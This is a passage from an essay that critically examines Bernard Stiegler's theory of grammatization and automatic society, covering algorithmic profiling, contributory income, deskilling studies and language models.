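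Another way to save the concept is to emphasize spatialization, but this seems to make it too broad. In his essay on automatic society, Stiegler defines grammatization as the "discretization, reproduction, and spatialization of temporal flows", and *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, an essay in *electronic book review*, treats spatialization as what recording and writing have in common. A record lays out a song along a spiral, but tree rings also lay out years in space, without anyone recording anything. It seems better to say that analogue recording is exact storage without discretization, and that sounds and photographs were fully grammatized only when they became digital.

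### Is a movement a mark?

Machines that do physical work raise a different problem, because a steam hammer strikes things and does not obviously write anything. Tinnell defends Stiegler using Derrida's broad sense of writing. A machine can hammer a nail when no carpenter is there, just as letters can repeat a speaker's words when the speaker has gone.

The comparison holds for repetition but not for much else. The chapter *"Motion" Machines and "Token" Machines* opens with the anthropologist François Sigaut's reminder that tools such as the hammer and the potter's wheel are not language. Its title suggests a useful distinction between motion machines, which transmit or transform movement, and token machines, which work on separate signs. The computer is the purest example of a token machine, since computing, as Lassègue and Longo describe it in *What is Turing's Comparison between Mechanism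 and Writing Worth?*, consists of checking and replacing letters in a sequence. A Jacquard loom combines the two, with cards that carry signs and hooks that carry out movements. Unlike a hammer blow, the cards can be stored or sent to another town.

The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785, drove its shuttle by cranks and cams and needed no cards to weave plain cloth. Its successors destroyed far more craft work than Jacquard's device did, ending hand-loom cotton weaving, which had employed over two hundred thousand people in Britain. The shape of a cam stores a movement, so Stiegler can still call it a tertiary retention. But a cam is continuous, like the groove of a record, so workers can lose their know-how to a machine without grammatization in the strict sense.

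### DNA and the meaning of "program"

Stiegler counts the sequencing of nucleotides, the units of DNA, as a recent stage of grammatization, and Tinnell describes the genome as a continuous flux that genetic engineers break down. Sequencing does produce marks, in the form of long strings of the letters A, C, G and T that researchers can store, copy and recombine. But DNA consisted of four kinds of separate unit long before anyone read it, so sequencing is more like copying a text into another script than writing down speech.

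*Unweaving the Program* (Vaccari, 2009) also criticizes Stiegler's use of biology. Stiegler takes the idea of a genetic program from the biologist François Jacob and extends it to culture, where programs stored outside the body shape what people do. Vaccari replies that even in biology DNA is not a complete set of instructions, since how a protein folds depends partly on conditions in the cell. He also complains that Stiegler inflates the word "program" "to the point of meaninglessness" by applying it to television programmes, film synopses, newspaper layouts, best sellers and compact discs.

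Stiegler had given a partial answer long before, in a 1986 essay translated as *Technologies of Memory and Imagination* (2018). He says that a television schedule and a piece of software both process stored memories to produce new ones, and that one must describe how such programs differ as well as what they share. This idea is definite and fits a schedule, which puts stored films in an order. But he then extends "program" to everything that formalizes "rhythms, repetitions, and habits", which would include a family's way of laying the table. He gives no example of a regular activity that is not a program, so Vaccari's complaint stands on this point.

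Vaccari's other main criticism is that Stiegler attends to inscription, which puts knowledge into objects, and neglects incorporation, the long training that puts skills into people's bodies. Stiegler has a better reply to this criticism, since he stresses the years it takes to become a reader and defines proletarianization by the absence of this kind of learning. But Vaccari also points out that much practical knowledge is hard to write down, even in biotechnology laboratories that try to turn it into software. A hand-loom weaver could feel when a thread was about to break, and nobody built that feeling into the power loom. It disappeared because people stopped weaving by hand, so it is misleading to say that the machine took it over.

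## Digital capture of behaviour and the automatic society

In *Die Aufklärung in the Age of Philosophical Engineering* (2012), a lecture to a web conference, Stiegler argues that digital technology is the latest stage of grammatization, in which a worldwide industry can collect and exploit the traces of every kind of behaviour. An online video service, for example, receives a signal whenever someone presses play, skips ahead or leaves, whereas a television station has to estimate its audience from a sample of households.

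A phone turns a walk into a list of times and coordinates. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* holds that services such as Facebook and Twitter do something similar to social relations. A friendship changes over years, and the friends may never name it. On Facebook, it becomes a link that one person requests and the other accepts. The company can then count the friends two strangers have in common and suggest that they connect.

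The walk fits Stiegler's definition well, because the continuous movement existed before the coordinates. Facebook's "like" button, introduced in 2009, fits less easily. Nobody had "liked" things in this way before the button existed, so the company created some of the behaviour it records, in a form that was already countable.

### An evening of videos

In an invented example, Nadia opens a video app at 20:04. She watches nine minutes of a ten-minute film about baking bread, leaves a news report after six seconds, and then watches a man repair an old clock, pausing once for forty seconds. The company's log has a line for each event, with the time, the video's number, the action and its length. It doesn't record that she paused to read a message from her sister, or that she meant to ring her back.

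Suppose the company has 2,000 earlier sessions with the same pattern. The viewer went on to another repair video in 1,240 of them, went on to another baking video in 460, and closed the app in 300. The estimated probabilities for Nadia's next step are therefore 62, 23 and 15 per cent. Real services fit statistical models to many more variables, but they also produce a ranking. Before the clock video ends, the app has lined up a film about restoring a radio, which will start in five seconds unless she stops it. She lets it run. The company adds her session to its data, so the next estimate for a repair video is based on 1,241 of 2,001 sessions.

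The log records this as a correct prediction. Nadia might have chosen another repair video anyway, or she might have rung her sister. The company can't tell from this session, because it showed her the predicted choice before she had chosen.

Stiegler analyses such situations with his theory of memory, which he summarises in the Nanjing lectures with the shorthand formula A = R3 (R/P). Attention (A) is an arrangement of retentions (R) and protentions (P), shaped by tertiary retentions (R3). In Nadia's case the tertiary retention is the log, which holds the traces of two thousand strangers as well as her own. The company uses it to infer what she will probably want, and presents the result while her own expectation is still forming. The new video then becomes part of her memory and influences what she expects next. Stiegler argues that companies can in this way "remotely control, one by one,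 the members of a network".

He supports this by noting that digital signals travel at about two hundred thousand kilometres per second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses. But signal speed matters much less than he suggests, since Nadia has five seconds to press "stop". The company is ahead of her because it did the ranking beforehand and made its choice the default. "Control" is also too strong a word for a probability of 62 per cent. And an automated protention is a protention only by analogy, because the app calculates but does not anticipate anything.

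According to Nony (2017), platforms that show people a stream of new content can leave them with a constant fear of missing out and with doubts that keep them from imagining a future of their own. Some users will recognize this, while others may just enjoy the film about the radio.

### From associated milieu to "net blues"

Stiegler once expected the internet to undo the damage done by broadcasting. The Ars Industrialis essay on memory calls it an associated milieu, because people who receive messages can also send them. Podcasts and free software seemed to show that the division between producers and consumers was ending, and Stiegler hoped for an industrial economy built on participation. The essay already mentions user profiling, but as another stage of grammatization rather than the network's main use.

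The association's *Vocabulary* gives equal weight to the participation the internet makes possible and to companies' use of it to take people's data for targeted marketing. The gains from recording social relations go entirely to the companies, against the interests of the members. In the 2012 lecture Stiegler still called for a new Enlightenment on the web, but warned that without a new kind of education, automata would slowly bypass people's minds. He wanted everyone to have a right, and a duty, to know about the invisible automatisms that might manipulate them. By 2016 he was telling students in Nanjing about the "net blues" of those, including himself and his friends, who had believed in the promises of the digital era.

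The change was largely in the web itself. In his introduction to Stiegler's *The Neganthropocene* (2018), the translator Daniel Ross dates the new period from September 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone, and June 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. He says social networks try to keep people inside a feed controlled by an algorithm and away from the older web of links. Stiegler's definition requires that participants help change the setting itself. People can still post whatever they like on these networks, but those who upload videos have no say in how the company ranks their videos.

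The concept of the associated milieu had a weakness from the start, as Simondon's example of the tidal turbine shows. The sea drives and cools the turbine but does not benefit from it. A video service likewise runs on what its viewers do, so it can be an associated milieu in Simondon's sense with the viewers in the position of the sea. A text published by the Biennale Warszawa uses the term in this less hopeful way to describe the apps and databases that a few platforms, mainly in two countries, control centrally.

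### The argument of *Automatic Society*

*Automatic Society, Volume 1* (2016; French original 2015) develops this disappointment into a theory of the economy, starting with behavioural traces. A factory owner needed engineers to study what workers did, whereas people who use digital networks record their own behaviour. Stiegler calls this "autocapture".

The next step is algorithmic governmentality, a concept Stiegler took from the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, divide it into three stages, which merge in practice. Companies and governments first collect huge amounts of unsorted data, which people leave behind more than they deliberately provide. Software then searches the data for correlations, without a hypothesis to test. Finally, organizations use the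 resulting profiles to anticipate what individuals will do, and adapt the offers, prices or warnings they receive.

In the nineteenth century the statistician Adolphe Quetelet compared people with an "average man", who was both a description and an ideal. Statisticians also had to agree on how to define categories such as unemployment, and citizens could dispute the definitions. Profiling seems to do without any such norm. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, an interview in the Green European Journal, Rouvroy says the very idea of the average disappears. This is somewhat exaggerated, since Nadia's 62 per cent is an average over a group. But nobody named the group or argued about who belonged in it, and Nadia doesn't know she is part of it.

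Crogan describes Stiegler as both adopting the concept and re-reading it critically, and Rouvroy's own position differs from his. She presented it at his seminar at the Centre Pompidou in October 2014, and Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016) published the session as *The Digital Regime of Truth*, a title she did not choose. A regime of truth, in Michel Foucault's sense, is a society's way of establishing what is true, for instance through trials, examinations and testimony. The 2013 article had described a new digital regime of truth, but Rouvroy now thought that such regimes were in crisis and that nothing had replaced them. A profile doesn't have to pass any test of truth, as long as it works. It reaches people as an alert that sets off a reflex, without giving them a reason they could examine.

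For Stiegler the main harm is the loss of knowledge, while Rouvroy is more concerned with people's freedom not to do, or not to suffer, what their profile makes likely. She imagines a life insurer that searches online forums for women who are victims of domestic violence and refuses to insure them because they may die early. The insurer treats such a woman as almost dead already, and everyone else stops sharing her risk. This is a serious injustice, but the concept of proletarianization does not cover it because the woman has not lost any skill.

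Rouvroy and Stiegler also disagree about where resistance can come from. Rouvroy finds it in what the data omit, such as projects people never carried out, things they might still do, misery, and pity. Stiegler wants to change the machines and teach people to use them.

Stiegler argues that automation has reached theoretical knowledge, so that scientists and decision-makers are losing the ability to theorize, as workers and consumers lost their own kinds of knowledge earlier. His main example is a 2008 *Wired* article in which Chris Anderson claimed that enough data would make theories unnecessary. In a lecture at Durham (Stiegler, 2015), Stiegler replies that knowledge is an open system, which people sustain by revising it, while a system that only recalculates from its own past is closed and will eventually fail.

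Stiegler also cites the testimony that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, gave to Congress in October 2008 about the financial crash. He interprets Greenspan's defence as a claim that nobody can theorize an automated financial system. But Greenspan also told Congress that the banks' risk models had failed because their data covered only two prosperous decades. This is a complaint about a bad theory based on too little data, so it supports Stiegler's warning about closed systems better than his claim that theory had disappeared.

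For much of the twentieth century, workers received part of the gains from rising productivity as wages and spent them on what industry made. If machines replace most employees, companies will lose their customers, so Stiegler concludes that societies need another way to distribute income.

### Work without employment

Stiegler separates employment, a job done for a wage, from work, through which people develop and share knowledge. Many jobs involve little work in this sense, and people do a lot of work outside employment, such as writing free software. He proposes a contributory income that would pay people to develop their capabilities, on condition that they regularly contribute to projects of social value. This condition distinguishes it from a basic income, which everyone receives.

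Stiegler's model is a French scheme, dating from 1936, for performers and film technicians, known as *intermittents du spectacle*. Those who work enough hours in a year, currently 507, receive unemployment benefit between contracts, when many rehearse, train or prepare new projects. Stiegler and his colleagues also planned a ten-year experiment in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris. One of its projects brought together parents, nurses and researchers in Saint-Denis to study small children's use of screens.

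The French scheme is an awkward model for a society without mass employment. It counts only hours paid for by an employer, and contributions from the rest of the workforce help finance it. If most jobs disappeared, much of this money would disappear too, so a contributory income would need another source of funding, such as a tax on profits. Someone would also have to decide which projects count as contributions.

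The book is also open to a political objection. *Proletarianisation isn't working*, its review in *Radical Philosophy*, opens with McDonald's workers campaigning for a $15 hourly minimum wage. Ed Rensi, a former head of the company, warned that their demand would only lead to more automation. In such a dispute, automation is partly a threat that one side makes, and a theory that treats the end of employment as a result of digital technology can make the threat seem inevitable. A critic can add that a contributory income would leave the machines and platforms with their present owners.

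Stiegler could reply that new owners would not bring back lost knowledge. Lenin, for instance, recommended that Soviet factories adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of dividing up tasks, and assembly-line workers there had no more need of a craft than those in Detroit. This reply is good on know-how but weak on power. When employers and some unions agreed to cut the *intermittents*' benefits in 2003, performers went on strike and the Avignon theatre festival had to cancel its season. Even the benefit scheme that Stiegler takes as his model has therefore depended on organized workers, whom he says little about in his proposal.

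### Deciding against the automatic result

"Disautomatization" is Stiegler's term for interpreting an automatic result and, where necessary, deciding against it. He relies on Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses, and reason, which brings things together in a judgement. People can delegate analysis to machines, but he holds that they cannot delegate interpretation, which means choosing between possibilities the analysis leaves open.

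Rouvroy's talk includes a good example, although she uses it for another purpose. Some courts use software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who follows a recommendation to refuse early release is safe from criticism, whereas one who releases the prisoner takes personal responsibility for any new crime. The judge disautomatizes the decision by reading the file, finding something that the profile ignores and giving reasons for a different result. Stiegler wants interpretations that other people can examine and accept, and that may give them new categories for later cases, so departing from the software's result by tossing a coin would not be enough. Disautomatization also depends on existing automatisms, such as the fluent reading that lets the judge interpret the file instead of spelling out every word.

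The claim that machines can never do this is less secure. In the Nanjing lectures, Stiegler cites AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, as a case of automated analysis. In the second game, the program made a move that some expert commentators took for a mistake. Professionals later studied its games and changed how they played. Players still had to work out why the move was good, but the new possibility came from the machine, and later systems have gone much further. A stronger version of the claim is that people who accept results they could not question have lost knowledge, however good the results are.

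### Jobs and skills since the book

*Automatic Society* opens with a July 2014 report in the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* that 43 to 50 per cent of jobs might disappear over the next ten to fifteen years in six countries, including France, Belgium and the United States. The best-known estimate of this kind came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who in 2013 put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. They asked which occupations computers could technically take over, and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost.

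The ten years ended in 2024 without any such loss. American payrolls grew from about 139 million jobs in July 2014 to more than 158 million at the start of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In France, the employment rate among people aged 15 to 64 rose from about 64 per cent in 2014 to about 69 per cent in 2025, according to the statistical office INSEE. There are signs of trouble for beginners, though. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. These figures refute only the ten-year version of the forecast, because its longer limit is 2029 and AI has improved a great deal since they were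 collected.

Stiegler's claim about knowledge doesn't depend on mass unemployment, because people can lose their skills while keeping their jobs. Two recent studies measured something close to this, though neither set out to test his theory. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier patients and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The drop is worrying because these were experienced doctors, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, and other changes at the centres may explain part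 of it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and were not significantly faster. The result fits Stiegler's account of proletarianization rather well, because these developers had failed to learn a new skill rather than lost an old one. It also supports his view that the same tool can be remedy or poison, since developers who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who just let it write the code.

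### Language models

Stiegler died in August 2020, about two months after OpenAI gave its first outside users access to GPT-3. The philosopher Anne Alombert, who worked with him, has extended his argument to language models. In *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025), she argues that people who let a model write for them hand over their capacity for expression, much as factory workers handed over their gestures to machines. Because a model calculates likely continuations from existing texts, she expects it to favour common phrases over unusual ones and make language more uniform. An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) partly supports her. Readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories also resembled each other more.

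Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) gives reason to doubt the contrast between living expression and mere calculation. Weatherby starts from structuralism, the theory that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs, rather than from Stiegler, and argues that language models have captured a good deal of language. He criticizes "remainder humanism", the habit of defending whatever machines cannot yet do as the truly human part. This criticism also applies to Rouvroy's search for what escapes the data. David Gunkel, in *AI Signals the Death of the Author* (2025), is closer to Derrida. He argues that readers have always given texts their meaning, so a text without a human author is less scandalous than it seems.

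Alombert can accept much of this. Even if a model produces meaningful sentences, a student who has never had to write one may be unable to judge them. Her claim about people is therefore easier to defend than any claim that the machine's language is meaningless.

Training a language model is less clearly a case of grammatization. The texts it learns from already consist of letters, so there is no continuous flow to break down. Software cuts the texts into short fragments, and training turns the relations between the fragments into billions of numbers, which nobody can read or rearrange as a printer rearranges type. Auroux's definition fits no better, because a model can follow the rules of French but does not set them out for a learner, as Palsgrave's grammar did.
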